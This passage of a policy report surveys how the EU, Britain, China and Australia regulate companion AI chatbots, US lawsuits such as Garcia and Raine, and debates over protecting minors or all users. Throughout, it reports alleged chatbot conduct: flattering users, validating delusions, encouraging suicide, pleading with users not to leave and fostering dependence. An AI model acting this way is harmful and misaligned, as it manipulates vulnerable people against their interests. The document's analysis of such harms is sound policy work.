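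In *The Ethical and Legal Complexities of Regulating Companion AI Chatbots*, Teo, Porsdam Mann and Jurcys (2027) describe vulnerabilities that emerge as people use a chatbot and that nobody could have fully specified beforehand. They argue that the AI Act is poorly suited to harm that is gradual, unintended and part of a relationship. For example, a language model can seem human even if nobody designed it to, so a company could deny that any technique was "purposefully" manipulative.

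SciencesPo's DIGILAW Clinique, a university law clinic, and BEUC, a European consumer organisation, go further and argue that the "significant harm" test often excludes psychological harm. That seems too pessimistic. The Act's preamble expressly includes harm to psychological health and harm that accumulates over time, and it does not require intent to cause harm. Because likely harm is enough, a regulator could also rely on experiments with many users instead of reconstructing what happened to one widower over a year.

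The bigger obstacle is that the trials and surveys of ordinary users have mostly found very small or undetectable average effects, which would make it hard to call a whole product harmful. A regulator would have a better chance of showing harm from a specific practice, such as encouraging a user's suicidal thoughts or validating a delusion.

The Act's rules on emotion recognition don't fill the gap either. *AI companions are breaking hearts. Policy hasn't noticed* (2025), an article from the University of Cambridge's Bennett School, points out that the rules cover only systems that use biometric data, such as a face or a voice. They don't apply to a chatbot that infers sadness from what someone types.

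### Disclosure and consumer law

Article 50 of the AI Act requires providers to design chatbots so that people know they are dealing with a machine, unless this is already obvious. The Act applies this duty from 2 August 2026. Providers must give the notice no later than the first interaction. Unlike Washington State's law, the Act does not require them to repeat it every few hours. The notice would do little for the widower, who knew from the start that he was talking to a machine.

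EU consumer law may be more useful. The Unfair Commercial Practices Directive bans misleading and aggressive practices that lead consumers to make decisions they would not otherwise have made about a product. An aggressive practice can involve undue influence, and the regulator doesn't have to prove significant harm. In its 2021 guidance, the European Commission counted continuing to use a service as one of these decisions. A companion that makes users feel guilty for saying goodbye might therefore break the directive, even if they never buy anything as a result.

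SciencesPo's DIGILAW Clinique and BEUC are less hopeful, because they consider the directive's assumptions outdated for digital products. Enforcement is also divided among national authorities, so a practice might lead to a fine in one country and no response in another. The two groups tested three chatbots and found that Replika had strong guardrails but fostered dependency, while Character.AI allowed deception and sexualised content without protections. Snapchat's My AI restricted features for young people but still raised concerns.

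The Digital Fairness Act, a planned EU consumer law, could settle some of these doubts. SciencesPo's DIGILAW Clinique and BEUC want it to ban addictive features, personalisation that exploits users, and chatbots that pose as licensed professionals. If the law banned specific features, regulators would not have to prove what a feature did to each user.

The EU's Digital Services Act already requires very large online platforms to assess and reduce systemic risks, but the threshold is 45 million monthly users in the EU, far more than Replika has worldwide.

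### Italy's action against Replika

The clearest European action against a companion chatbot has come under data protection law. In February 2023, Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, ordered Replika's maker, Luka, to stop processing Italian users' data, citing risks to children and emotionally vulnerable people. In May 2025, the Garante announced a €5 million fine. According to SciencesPo's DIGILAW Clinique and BEUC, it fined Luka because the company had not identified a legal basis for processing the data, had an inadequate privacy policy and had not properly checked users' ages.

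The case supports the view that existing law can apply to companion chatbots. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, covers almost everything a companion chatbot does, since it can't remember a user's troubles without processing personal data. A regulator can also stop the processing while it investigates, which for a companion app means stopping the service.

But none of the three failings concerned emotional dependency. A company could find a legal basis, rewrite its privacy policy, check ages and still sell adults a companion that begs them to stay. Regulators could apply the GDPR more broadly by questioning whether someone deeply attached to a chatbot can freely consent to its use of their most intimate disclosures. SciencesPo's DIGILAW Clinique and BEUC raise this doubt, particularly for vulnerable users.

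European regulators can punish some practices that cause dependency, but no provision names dependency as a harm. They have to present a case as manipulation, undue influence or misuse of data, each of which requires different proof.

### Britain's gap for private conversations

Britain's Online Safety Act, which the communications regulator Ofcom enforces, was designed for services where users see one another's content. The Bennett School explains that it covers companion chatbots when they let people share content. Ofcom treats AI-generated content on these services like any other user content, so the Act probably covers an app where people publish characters for others to use. It also covers services that provide pornography and chatbots that search the web. Ofcom can fine companies up to £18 million or 10% of their worldwide revenue, whichever is higher.

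A companion chatbot that only talks to one person in private can fall outside the Act. This is the Act's largest gap, and private conversation is also where chatbots differ most from social media. Even where the Act applies, its duties concern illegal content and content harmful to children. The Bennett School argues that the Act misses the main risk, which is a design that leads users to believe the chatbot cares about them.

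In February 2026, the government announced that it would make all chatbot providers comply with the Act's duties on illegal content. The duties would then cover a private chatbot that encourages suicide, which is a crime, but not one that flatters a lonely adult or discourages him from seeing friends, because neither is illegal.

### China's rules on emotional dependence

In a 2025 survey of more than 8,500 Chinese minors, over 20% said they wanted to chat only with AI and not with real people, according to Xinhua's *China introduces rules to rein in AI companion bots* (2026). In December 2025, the Cyberspace Administration of China (2025), the country's internet regulator, published draft rules on "human-like interaction services". It issued the final version with four other government bodies in April 2026, and the rules took effect on 15 July.

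The draft covered any AI product that imitated a human personality and interacted emotionally with users. The Carnegie Endowment (2026), an American think tank, noted that this definition might cover only companions or nearly all chatbots. The final rules cover only "ongoing" emotional interaction. They exclude customer service, work assistants, education and similar services, unless these also provide ongoing emotional interaction. As in California, whether the rules apply therefore depends more on what a chatbot does than on what its maker calls it.

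According to *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026), a guide by the law firm Latham & Watkins, operators may not make replacing human contact or inducing addiction a goal of the service. They may not pander to users to the point of creating dependence and damaging users' real relationships, or manipulate users into unreasonable decisions that harm their interests. If a user shows signs of excessive dependence, the operator must display a pop-up reminding them that AI is generating the replies.

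When a user asks to exit, the rules require the service to stop promptly and forbid it from obstructing them by continuing the conversation. This appears to ban the "one more thing" line that kept people chatting longest in the experiment by De Freitas and colleagues, and a regulator wouldn't have to prove that anyone had designed the line to keep users chatting. Operators must also warn users before closing a service, where they can.

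Several provisions changed between the draft and the final text.

| Subject | December 2025 draft | Final rules |
|---|---|---|
| User states an intention to attempt suicide | A person takes over the conversation, and the operator contacts a guardian or emergency contact | The operator intervenes and contacts a guardian or emergency contact, but a person need not take over |
| Minors | Emotional companionship allowed with a guardian's consent | No virtual partners or relatives; under-14s need consent for other human-like services |
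| Older people | No imitation of their relatives or other specific people in their lives | Risk warnings and guidance on healthy use, but no such ban |
| Two hours of continuous use | Reminder to stop for a while | Reminder to watch the time |
| Training on users' conversations | Separate consent needed for all interaction data | Separate consent needed only for sensitive personal information |
| Fines under the rules themselves | None | Up to 200,000 yuan (about $30,000) |

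The final version is stricter about minors and adds fines, but it is more lenient on the other points in the table. Dropping the human takeover makes the rules much easier for a large service to follow, but removes a check before the operator contacts someone's family. Because even good detectors raise many false alarms, automatic alerts would often frighten the relatives of people who were safe. The duty to contact family covers adults as well as children and, unlike Adam's Law in California, has no exception for a guardian who is the source of the danger.

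The fines are tiny for a large company, but regulators can also suspend new registrations or close a service. Operators must submit a safety assessment before launching a human-like service, and again when they reach one million registered users or 100,000 monthly users. App stores must check that an operator has done this before listing its app. The rules that protect users from manipulation also ban content that undermines state power or "socialist core values", which extends political censorship to users' private conversations.

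### What happened when China's rules took effect

Several companies removed features instead of adapting them. ByteDance's Doubao, China's most popular chatbot, announced in early July that it would close the feature that let users create their own AI characters. Its notice directed users to a separate companion app, according to *ByteDance, Alibaba pull AI companions as Beijing tightens rules* (2026). Alibaba's Qwen and Tencent's Yuanbao also withdrew their characters.

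Zhang Linghan, a law professor at China University of Political Science and Law, said in *Changes in Human-Like Interaction Services* (Nandu N Video, 2026) that the platforms had too many characters to check whether each one offered ongoing emotional company, so it was safer to close the feature. Another commentator told the outlet that regulators in Shanghai had already removed 14,000 characters that broke the rules.

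Specialist companion apps changed too. MoMood suspended its service in May. When reporters tested it in July, users under 18 had to provide a guardian's details and could choose only English practice or characters offering help with emotions. *Drawing Safety Boundaries for AI Companionship* (Zhong, 2026) found that adults on MoMood and another app, EVE, now had to enter their name, their identity number and an emergency contact's phone number. Some apps locked minors out between 10 p.m. and 6 a.m.

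Compliance was uneven. After the rules took effect, Nandu N Video found that another app had added identity checks but still offered sexualised characters, including one described as a 16-year-old girl. On 20 July, the Cyberspace Administration announced a four-month campaign to protect minors online. Peng (2026) reports in *AI Companion Investigation, Continued* that the campaign's targets include AI characters that produce suggestive or vulgar content.

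The changes distressed some users. China Newsweek's *Borderline Content, Ended Overnight* (2026) describes a woman whose boyfriend had died in a car crash in late June. She built a Doubao character with a copy of his voice and their shared memories. Four days after finishing it, she learned that the feature would close. She said it felt like losing him again. Doubao gave users about 12 days' notice and kept their data available until October, which was better than no warning but did little to help someone in mourning.

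Nobody has yet shown whether the rules have reduced dependence. Zhang Linghan thinks the hardest part is deciding when to intervene, because the rules set no measurable threshold for addiction or emotional crisis. Dong and Wang (2026), in *Precise Regulation of AI Human-Like Interaction Services*, criticise the reliance on a single criterion to decide who is vulnerable and want the rules to consider users' mental state as well. That change would help the widower, who is neither a child nor necessarily old.

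### Australia's codes and its new duty of care

In September 2025, Australia's online safety regulator, the eSafety Commissioner, registered six industry codes that cover companion chatbots, app stores and other services, according to eSafety's *New industry codes seek to take on AI chatbots that encourage suicide*. The codes took effect in March 2026. Companion chatbots must either prevent sexually explicit and other age-inappropriate content or use age assurance to keep children away from it. They must also provide crisis and mental health information (eSafety, 2026).

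The industry wrote the codes, and the regulator accepted them after public consultation. eSafety's *Age restricted Material Codes fact sheet* (2026) says the regulator will take enforcement action where non-compliance is systemic. A company can be fined only if it disobeys a direction to comply, and the penalty can reach A$49.5 million.

Australia's eSafety Commissioner has got some of its most useful results by demanding information. In October 2025, it sent legal notices to four companion chatbot companies, including Character.AI's maker. According to eSafety, Nomi and Chub AI reported having no dedicated trust and safety staff or moderators. Many of the services did not check their output for child sexual abuse material. Character.AI's maker said it had made or planned changes, including age assurance and limits on open-ended chat, according to Digital Policy Alert's *eSafety Commissioner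 published interim findings concerning Character Technologies*.

A companion chatbot could comply with the codes and still encourage a teenager to give up her friends, as long as it avoided explicit or otherwise restricted content. On 25 November 2026, Parliament passed a "digital duty of care" under which companies could face multibillion-dollar fines for failing to prevent foreseeable harm, according to ABC News' *Australia passes online safety law, putting Big Tech at risk* (2026). The law covers AI chatbot providers and requires them to address risks from their features as well as their content, as Telecompaper's *Australia passes Digital Duty of Care legislation for online platforms* reports.

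In October, the House of Representatives had added a clause to the bill covering chatbot conduct that "simulates emotional intimacy and encourages or fosters a child's dependence" in place of human relationships, as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Chatbot Emotional Intimacy Ban Bill Passes House* (2026). The clause requires both simulated intimacy and encouragement of dependence, so a warm reply to a 14-year-old would not be enough. TechRadar's *Australia government wants to ban AI chatbots that create ‘emotional intimacy’* reports that critics called the bill an "Orwellian" system of censorship. That objection is weaker against the chatbot clause than against rules on human speech, because the clause targets a product's conduct towards children.

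The new law's first powers took effect by early December, but they mainly concern fake nude images and removing harmful material, according to Telecompaper's *Australia introduces faster online abuse takedowns and higher penalties*. The law has therefore not yet been tested on companion chatbots.

### Effects, content or product duties

The widower's companion chatbot might plead with him to stay each time he says goodbye, and a 15-year-old girl's might act as her boyfriend. The four regulatory systems treat these cases very differently.

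| | Pleads with an adult who wants to leave | Acts as a 15-year-old's boyfriend |
|---|---|---|
| European Union | Unlawful if a regulator can prove manipulation and likely significant harm, or undue influence under consumer law | No specific ban, but unlawful if it exploits her age and significant harm is likely |
| Britain | Not covered | Restricted only if the service is covered and the content is illegal or harmful to children |
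| China | Banned | Banned |
| Australia | Not covered by the codes | Codes restrict sexual content; the House's clause would apply if the chatbot fostered dependence in place of human relationships |

The EU's main bans depend on a chatbot's effects, so they can cover future manipulative techniques, but only after a regulator has gathered evidence that is hard to get. Britain's law and Australia's codes mostly restrict content, which a regulator can check fairly easily in a transcript. But checking content will miss harm that builds up through replies that are each acceptable on their own. Australia's duty of care could reach further if the regulator uses it against harmful design.

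China mostly prescribes what the product must do, such as show a reminder after two hours or stop when told to, which inspectors can easily check. But a company can add every required pop-up and still build a product that people struggle to leave. Yao Rong, an education professor in Shanghai, told Zhong that regulators should also ask whether the design draws users into continued interaction and whether the company acts effectively once it finds a risk.

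## What can lawsuits do for users who were harmed?

A regulator can order a company to change its chatbot, but a family that has lost someone usually has to sue to get compensation. Dozens of people in the United States have sued. None of the cases described here had reached a verdict by the start of December 2026, so the plaintiffs' accounts of what the chatbots did are still allegations.

### Garcia v. Character Technologies

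Sewell Setzer III was 14 when he died by suicide in 2024. That October his mother, Megan Garcia, sued Character.AI's maker, its founders and Google. She alleges that he became addicted to a chatbot based on a *Game of Thrones* character, fell in love with it and took its replies as encouragement to die.

The companies asked the court to dismiss the case. At this stage, a judge assumes the alleged facts are true and decides only whether they could support a legal claim. In May 2025, Judge Anne Conway let most of the claims proceed. She rejected one, for intentionally inflicting emotional distress, because she did not consider the company's conduct outrageous enough.

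The judge also let Garcia sue Google as the maker of a component, because Garcia alleged that Google had built the original model and helped integrate it into the app. In *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, a critical commentary on the ruling, Goldman worries that this reasoning could make any developer liable for what other companies build with its model.

In January 2026, the companies agreed in principle to settle. They did not disclose the terms, and the court filings contain no admission of liability, according to Fortune (2026). Duffy reported for CNN that they also settled four other cases, in New York, Colorado and Texas. The court then dismissed Garcia's case, giving the parties 90 days to finalise the agreement or reopen the case for good cause, according to JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026). Because of the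 settlement, the best-known ruling on chatbot harm was not tested at trial.

### Raine and the other suits against OpenAI

Adam Raine died by suicide in spring 2025, aged 16. His parents sued OpenAI that August, alleging that ChatGPT had isolated him from his family and become his "suicide coach". It was the first suit of its kind against the company, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025).

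*OpenAI Says ChatGPT Can't Be Blamed For Teen's Suicide* (Kang, 2025) reports that OpenAI replied that the boy's misuse of ChatGPT had caused his actions. *OpenAI Disputes Liability in Teen Suicide Case* (Particle.news) reports that the company also cited earlier risk factors and said ChatGPT had prompted him more than 100 times to seek crisis help. Both sides could be right about what ChatGPT wrote, because a chatbot can keep recommending a helpline while its other replies make things worse.

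Seven more suits followed in November 2025. According to Fortune (2025), the plaintiffs allege that OpenAI released GPT-4o too early, despite internal warnings that it was dangerously sycophantic. Four suits concern people who died by suicide: Amaurie Lacey, 17, Zane Shamblin, 23, Joshua Enneking, 26, and Joseph Ceccanti, 48 (ages from The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases*, 2026). In the other three, Allan Brooks, Hannah Madden and Jacob Irwin are suing over harm to themselves.

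In February 2026, a California judge grouped 12 cases, including Raine, so that one court could manage them together. San Francisco Superior Court's *Order Re* (2026) records that OpenAI supported this and Adam's father opposed it. The order also paused the cases until a new judge took over. Swift's *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward* (2026) reports that the plaintiffs' lawyers told the court in July to expect at least 50 cases, and that the litigation could last for years. By 1 December, the group had grown to 33 cases and was before Judge Ethan Schulman, according to Focal News' *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026).

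Several of the newer plaintiffs are adults who say ChatGPT reinforced their delusions. Mariah Hill longed to communicate with a loved one who had died, and Garrett Works wanted a reliable source of information. Both allege that months of conversation led to psychosis, and their lawyers at Tech Justice Law (2026) say both are recovering. A man with bipolar disorder alleges that ChatGPT deepened his delusions and encouraged him to attempt suicide, according to Law360's *Calif. Man Says ChatGPT Fueled Bipolar Delusion, Self-Harm*.

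The same lawyers represent the family of Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old from Lebanon who died by suicide in April 2026. They allege that ChatGPT drew him, unprompted, into philosophical conversations that convinced him life was suffering. They also say he had no history of mental illness. If that is true, OpenAI would have less scope to argue, as it did in Raine, that earlier risk factors were to blame.

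Other plaintiffs never used the chatbot. The estate of Suzanne Adams, 83, alleges that ChatGPT intensified her son's paranoid delusions and directed them at her before he killed her and himself (Fortune, 2025). Families of people killed or injured in a school shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, are suing OpenAI for not reporting the attacker, whose account the company had flagged for "gun violence activity and planning", according to Michigan Public (2026).

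### What a plaintiff has to prove

Most plaintiffs combine several legal theories in one lawsuit, in case some fail.

| Theory | What the plaintiff must prove |
|---|---|
| Defective design | The chatbot is a product, its design was unsafe, and the design caused the injury |
| Failure to warn | The company knew or should have known of a danger, did not warn of it adequately, and a warning would have prevented the injury |
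| Negligence | The company owed a duty of care, took less care than a reasonable company would, and so caused the injury |
| Unfair or deceptive practice | The company misled consumers or treated them unfairly, and (in most private suits) the plaintiff lost something as a result |

Design claims appeal to plaintiffs because, under strict liability, a company can be liable for a defective product even if it was careful. But strict liability applies only to products, and courts do not usually treat words or ideas as products.

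Judge Conway treated Character.AI as a product where the alleged defect lay in the app's design, such as its lack of age checks, but not where it lay in the ideas the app expressed. Goldman calls this distinction illusory, because nobody can discuss an app's defects without discussing what the app does. That objection is good when the alleged defect is sycophancy, which consists of what the chatbot writes. It is weaker when the alleged defect is a missing age check or the lack of an alert to a parent, because a court can judge either without ruling on the chatbot's replies.

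Her ruling does not bind the California court, which has not yet decided whether ChatGPT is a product. OpenAI calls it "a software-based service" in its filings there, according to National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026). Courts have split on the same question about social media. One California judge found Facebook more like a service than a product, while a federal judge examined each disputed feature separately.

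If ChatGPT counts as a product, the plaintiffs must still show that its design was defective. The Raines argue that ChatGPT was less safe than an ordinary customer would expect, according to *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026). Courts may also compare a design's risks with its benefits and ask whether a safer alternative was feasible. The National Law Review points out that this test is hard to apply to a language model, because no particular piece of programming produces a given reply.

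But plaintiffs may not need to trace a reply to its source. They could instead show that another version of the same chatbot, or a competitor's chatbot, handled similar conversations better. OpenAI reported that its October 2025 update greatly reduced bad replies, which is evidence that a safer design was possible. Courts often bar plaintiffs from using later improvements to prove carelessness, but California allows such evidence in strict liability cases, which is another reason the dispute over the word "product" matters.

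### Warnings, duties and promises

Garcia's failure-to-warn claim rests on her statement that she would have kept Sewell off the app if she had known the dangers. Goldman asks whether she would have seen a warning, since her son was the user. If the warning is meant for the user, the plaintiff has to show that it would have changed what happened. This is hard because people who know they are talking to a machine still become attached to it.

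In a negligence case, much depends on what the company could foresee. Judge Conway accepted, for the purposes of the motion, that releasing Character.AI to the public created a foreseeable risk that the companies could control. In a suit over a 2025 shooting at Florida State University, OpenAI argues that it could not have known what the attacker planned and had no duty to warn anyone, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*.

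That argument would be harder to make about Tumbler Ridge, where the plaintiffs say OpenAI had already flagged the account. A company that monitors conversations learns things that plaintiffs can use against it. This could discourage monitoring unless courts also hold companies responsible for dangers they could have detected but chose not to look for.

Four of the first eight cases in the California group also rely on negligence per se, which uses the breach of a safety law as evidence of negligence. The state chatbot laws could make such claims easier in future because they specify what operators must do.

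Deception claims concern what a company led people to believe. Garcia pointed to Character.AI characters that insisted they were real people and others labelled "Psychologist" or "Therapist". Goldman considers such characters part of the app's content, closer to a game than to advertising. A company's direct assurances to parents are a better basis for a claim, though the company can argue that a word like "safe" is too vague to be a factual promise.

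### Proving that a chatbot caused a death

Causation is the hardest part of most of these cases. Courts have traditionally treated suicide as the person's own act, which can break the causal link between a defendant's conduct and the death. Courts make exceptions, for example where the defendant had a duty to prevent the suicide or caused the mental state that led to it. A defendant can also be liable when the chatbot was only one of several causes. In California, it is generally enough that the defendant's conduct was a substantial factor in the harm.

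The plaintiff must show that the chatbot more likely than not caused the harm. In lawsuits over toxic chemicals, where nobody can observe what caused a particular cancer, courts often ask whether exposure at least doubled the risk. Suppose that in a group of 100,000 similar people, 20 would die by suicide in a year without a chatbot and 30 with one. The chatbot would account for ten of the 30 deaths, so the chance that it caused any particular death would be one in three. That chance would exceed one-half only if more than 40 people died with a chatbot.

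No study has measured such an effect for chatbots, and the evidence on delusions comes mostly from case reports. Death totals could also mislead if chatbots prevent some deaths and cause others. A plaintiff is therefore unlikely to win a case with population figures alone.

Unlike people injured by chemicals, plaintiffs have a dated record of the exposure. A chat log may show whether a user planned to talk to a parent until the chatbot discouraged it, or had decided to die before the subject came up in the chat. It can't show what the person would have done without the chatbot, and it leaves out much of their life, but it gives a jury much better evidence about one death than any population average could.

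Causation may be easier to prove when the plaintiff survives and can testify. Brooks, Hill and others can explain which replies they believed and why. A company can still argue that the illness caused the heavy use rather than the reverse, particularly if the plaintiff had been ill before.

### Is a chatbot's reply protected speech?

The First Amendment limits the government's power to punish speech, and courts apply it to civil lawsuits too. Character.AI argued that its users had a right to receive what the chatbot wrote. Judge Conway agreed that the company could assert its users' rights, but said she was not prepared, at that stage, to hold that the model's output was speech. She thought the companies had failed to explain why words strung together by a language model should count as speech.

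Goldman considers the ruling plainly wrong, since speech is words strung together. Goldman also cites an Illinois case in which a court rejected claims that Roblox was addictive, reasoning that expression does not lose protection for being engaging. AEI's *Is Chatbot Output Speech?* (2025) rejects the ruling too. FIRE's *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc* describes Character.AI's argument that the First Amendment has barred similar claims against other media for decades, and calls the judge's analysis cursory.

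The critics are probably right that a chatbot's replies are speech in the ordinary sense. A person's right to read them does not depend on who or what wrote them. But this would not settle the lawsuits, because legal protection depends on the kind of speech and on what the law restricts. In 2014, for example, Minnesota's supreme court struck down a ban on encouraging or advising suicide but upheld a ban on assisting it. A court might protect a bleak discussion of philosophy but not practical help with a suicide.

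Design claims also avoid part of the problem. Goldman responded to the ruling by arguing that the First Amendment bars the government from requiring age checks online, so an app could not be defective for lacking them. But in June 2025, the US Supreme Court upheld a Texas law requiring pornography sites to check ages. That decision undermines his argument at least for sexual content, but does not settle the issue for ordinary conversation.

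The same dispute affects the new chatbot laws. New York's ban on flattering minors directly restricts what a chatbot may write, so it would be more open to a free-speech challenge than California's limits on session length. If courts decide that a chatbot's output is not speech, states would have much more freedom to regulate it, including for political reasons.

Companies also invoke Section 230, a federal law that protects online services from most liability for content supplied by others. It fits chatbots less well than social media because the company's own model writes the replies. Even social media companies can lose on this defense when plaintiffs sue over an app's design, as happened before a California judge in November 2025 (Atkins, 2025, *Social Media Apps Must Face Jury After Section 230 Loss*).

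### What the states want

State attorneys general can sue for the public without representing any particular victim. In December 2025, 42 of them warned AI companies in writing about sycophantic and delusional replies. Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026, and the Canadian province of British Columbia did so in September. On 14 October, Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia filed separate suits in their own courts.

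The eight suits share lawyers and long identical passages, according to *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026). Their main claim is that OpenAI falsely assured people, especially parents, that ChatGPT was safe. As examples, they cite the app's 12+ and 13+ age ratings and an unfulfilled pledge to spend more computing power on safety research. The states also allege that OpenAI used children's data without proper consent, and they cite sycophancy and simulated emotion as ways of keeping users engaged and dependent.

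This approach avoids much of the difficulty over causation, because a state can generally show that a company's claims were likely to mislead consumers without proving that ChatGPT caused any particular death. It still has to identify the claims and show that they were misleading when OpenAI made them. The states also allege that OpenAI created a public nuisance by endangering residents' health, and that allegation is likely to raise the question of causation again.

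Stanciuc reports that the plaintiffs want court orders changing how ChatGPT works, civil penalties, damages and the deletion of data. They also want to stop OpenAI from developing models that can improve themselves unless the company meets safety conditions. That demand has little to do with protecting people who confide in a chatbot, and it could distract from claims that are easier to prove.

OpenAI answers that it has built protections for teenagers and wants rules for the whole industry. It says ChatGPT is for people aged 13 and over, that under-18s need a parent's permission, and that teenagers spend less than 15 minutes a day on it on average, according to Levy (2026), in *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults*. We can learn little from that average about the few teenagers who talk to it for hours. OpenAI has a stronger point about timing, because all the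 states' allegations may concern events before it launched ChatGPT for Teens in August, according to Fortune's *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (2026). The states reply that it is far from clear that the current version is less dangerous.

Coordinated state suits can secure both money and stronger protections. In August, Meta agreed to pay $18 billion and strengthen its protections to settle claims by nearly every state over children's safety on Facebook and Instagram.

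### What litigation can and cannot add

Lawsuits can force a company to hand over evidence that researchers never see. The plaintiffs in the California group expect terabytes of data and sworn testimony from employees, which could show whether anyone at OpenAI warned that GPT-4o was dangerously sycophantic and how managers responded. In a case against the maker of a companion app, internal messages might show whether anyone had asked for the chatbot to plead with users not to leave. Such evidence could also help regulators if it becomes public.

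Companies can ask courts to keep documents secret, and a settlement can end a case before the public sees them. A settlement may well be the best outcome for a grieving family, since it brings money without years of hearings about their child's private messages. However, it leaves other families without a ruling they can rely on.

Compensation is the other main advantage of lawsuits, and it is available to adults, who get less protection than children under most of the new state laws. Courts can also act quickly when the danger is immediate. In April 2026, a woman sued OpenAI, saying her ex-boyfriend had used ChatGPT to plan threats against her. Within days, a judge ordered the company to keep his account blocked and give her lawyers his chat logs, according to Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says*.

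Most cases proceed far more slowly than the products change. A jury may decide whether GPT-4o was defective long after OpenAI withdrew it from most users. Courts in different states may also reach conflicting conclusions about the same design, whereas a regulator can set one standard before a product is released.

Lawsuits also favour people with a severe, provable injury, a surviving chat log and a lawyer. A student who gradually stopped seeing her flatmates and ringing her sister would have little to sue over, even if thousands of others had the same experience. Fear of liability could also make chatbots worse for people in distress. For example, a company might end every conversation that mentions suicide to reduce its legal risk.

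## Whom should the rules protect, and what should they regulate?

Most of the new American rules protect children more than adults. Campaigners, companies and scholars disagree about whether the rules should do this, and about whether to regulate what a chatbot writes or how a company builds it.

In August 2026, JCOTS, the Virginia legislature's technology commission, recommended a new chatbot law based on six principles:

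1. Reduce extreme harms for all users, for example by requiring crisis protocols.
2. Target design features rather than content.
3. Require transparency, including risk assessments and reports of serious incidents.
4. Preserve users' choice, with risky features off until a user turns them on.
5. Review what the law has achieved after a year.
6. Consult the people affected, including young people.

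JCOTS advises legislators and sells no product. It took advice from technology trade associations and advocacy groups, and its principles read like a compromise between them, but most of the principles are still in dispute.

### Minors only, or everyone?

Public Citizen, a consumer group that lobbies and sues for stricter regulation, has drafted a model state law that mainly protects minors. Claypool (2026), in *Counterfeit Companionship*, calls protecting children the "obvious first step" and says vulnerable adults need further measures. Starting with children is sensible because they are still developing and the public accepts limits on them that it would reject for adults.

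The research institute Data & Society wants legislators to go further now. It spent more than a year talking to users, clinicians and developers. *Protecting the Public from Chatbot Harms* (Oduro, 2026) reports that people turned to general-purpose chatbots when they were alone, often to voice shame or grief they felt they could not share elsewhere. Oduro argues that chatbots can escalate distress or mimic intimacy for users of any age, so limits on features that encourage dependence should cover everyone. Interviews can show that adults are harmed, but not how often, or whether they face as much risk as a 14-year-old. JCOTS also found documented harm among both adults and minors, but it consulted Oduro, so the two sources are not fully independent.

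OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, says he wants to "treat adult users like adults", a phrase that Claypool quotes critically. There is a serious argument for this. An adult who knows that a chatbot is a machine and enjoys its company hurts nobody else. The law lets adults drink, gamble and stay with partners who are bad for them, and a legislator who calls someone's attachment unhealthy knows very little about that person's life. Some supporters of strong regulation share some of this concern about judging people's attachments. In *Regulating Artificial Intimacy*, Fraser, Szczuka and Ciriello (2026) warn against treating users as ill and point out that people rarely describe similar bonds between humans as dependency.

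Many of the proposed rules restrict the company and leave the user free. This answers Altman better than Claypool's reply that he really wants to treat adults "like guinea pigs". For example, a rule against chatbots trying to make users feel guilty for saying goodbye protects their choice to leave. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that supportive relationships can strengthen autonomy, while emotional dependence may weaken it. Respect for autonomy therefore supports some protections for adults but counts against others, such as a daily time limit or a ban on romantic characters, which would override what an adult wants.

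Fraser and colleagues treat vulnerability as something that comes and goes with a person's circumstances, which makes it hard to protect people by sorting them into groups. Suppose a 45-year-old bookkeeper has used a chatbot for invoices for two years. In March her husband leaves, and she starts talking to the chatbot every night. By the next winter she has recovered. An age check would class her as an adult throughout, and her answers to questions at sign-up would have shown no sign of a problem. Automated detection might pick up the change, but only if the company monitored everyone's conversations and accepted many false alarms.

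The bookkeeper can rely only on protections that were already in place in March. This is a good argument for covering everyone, but only with rules that place little burden on other adults, since most of them don't need help in any given month. A ban on manipulative goodbyes is clearly such a rule. Adjustable settings, which JCOTS recommends as a way to preserve choice, would help her less, because she could choose the most affectionate version when she was most distressed.

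One prominent proposal has moved in the opposite direction. Winters, Williams and Bouffard (2026), in *People-First Chatbot Bill*, wrote a model bill for the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), the Consumer Federation of America and the children's advocacy group Fairplay. They say it "intentionally protects all users". The January version would have required companies to assess and reduce risks to all users every month. The June version still requires companies to assess the risks of emotional dependence and compulsive use, but they have to disable risky features only for users they know, or should know, are under 18. The bill doesn't explain the change. Adults would still benefit from its privacy and liability rules, but a company could leave the risky features on for adults such as the bookkeeper.

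### Design or content?

The main reason to regulate design is that harm can build up through replies that are each acceptable. JCOTS suggests that the default version of every chatbot should limit sycophancy, avoid personal pronouns and simulated empathy, and be incapable of romantic or sexual conversation. Users who wanted more intimacy would have to create an account and turn it on. JCOTS would also consider basing exemptions on how a chatbot works instead of what it is for, so one that can't remember earlier conversations might qualify.

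The case against sycophancy has grown stronger. JCOTS describes an experiment with 3,000 people in which uncritical affirmation from AI made later conversations with humans feel like more effort. People who talked to the sycophantic AI were also less satisfied with their real social lives. Flattery might therefore weaken friendships even if the chatbot never criticizes them.

The main objection, which JCOTS accepts, is that the same features also help people. Follow-up questions can prolong a conversation or help someone learn, and an uncritical listener can make it easier to think about something shameful. With memory, a bereaved user doesn't have to explain the death again in every conversation.

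ITIF, a Washington technology think tank, argues that removing affirming language would take away the reason many people use chatbots. It cites the *Science* experiments on sycophancy as proof that users prefer flattering models. But flattery in those experiments also made people less willing to apologise after a quarrel, so users' preferences are a poor guide to what benefits them.

The month-long British trial that varied a chatbot's warmth is better evidence. Warmer versions increased attachment without any detectable benefit to emotional health, so making chatbots less warm by default would probably do the average user little harm. The trial assigned its volunteers to a chatbot, however, and people who deliberately seek out a companion might lose more. Removing all simulated empathy would be riskier, because feeling heard accounted for most of the brief relief from loneliness in earlier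 experiments.

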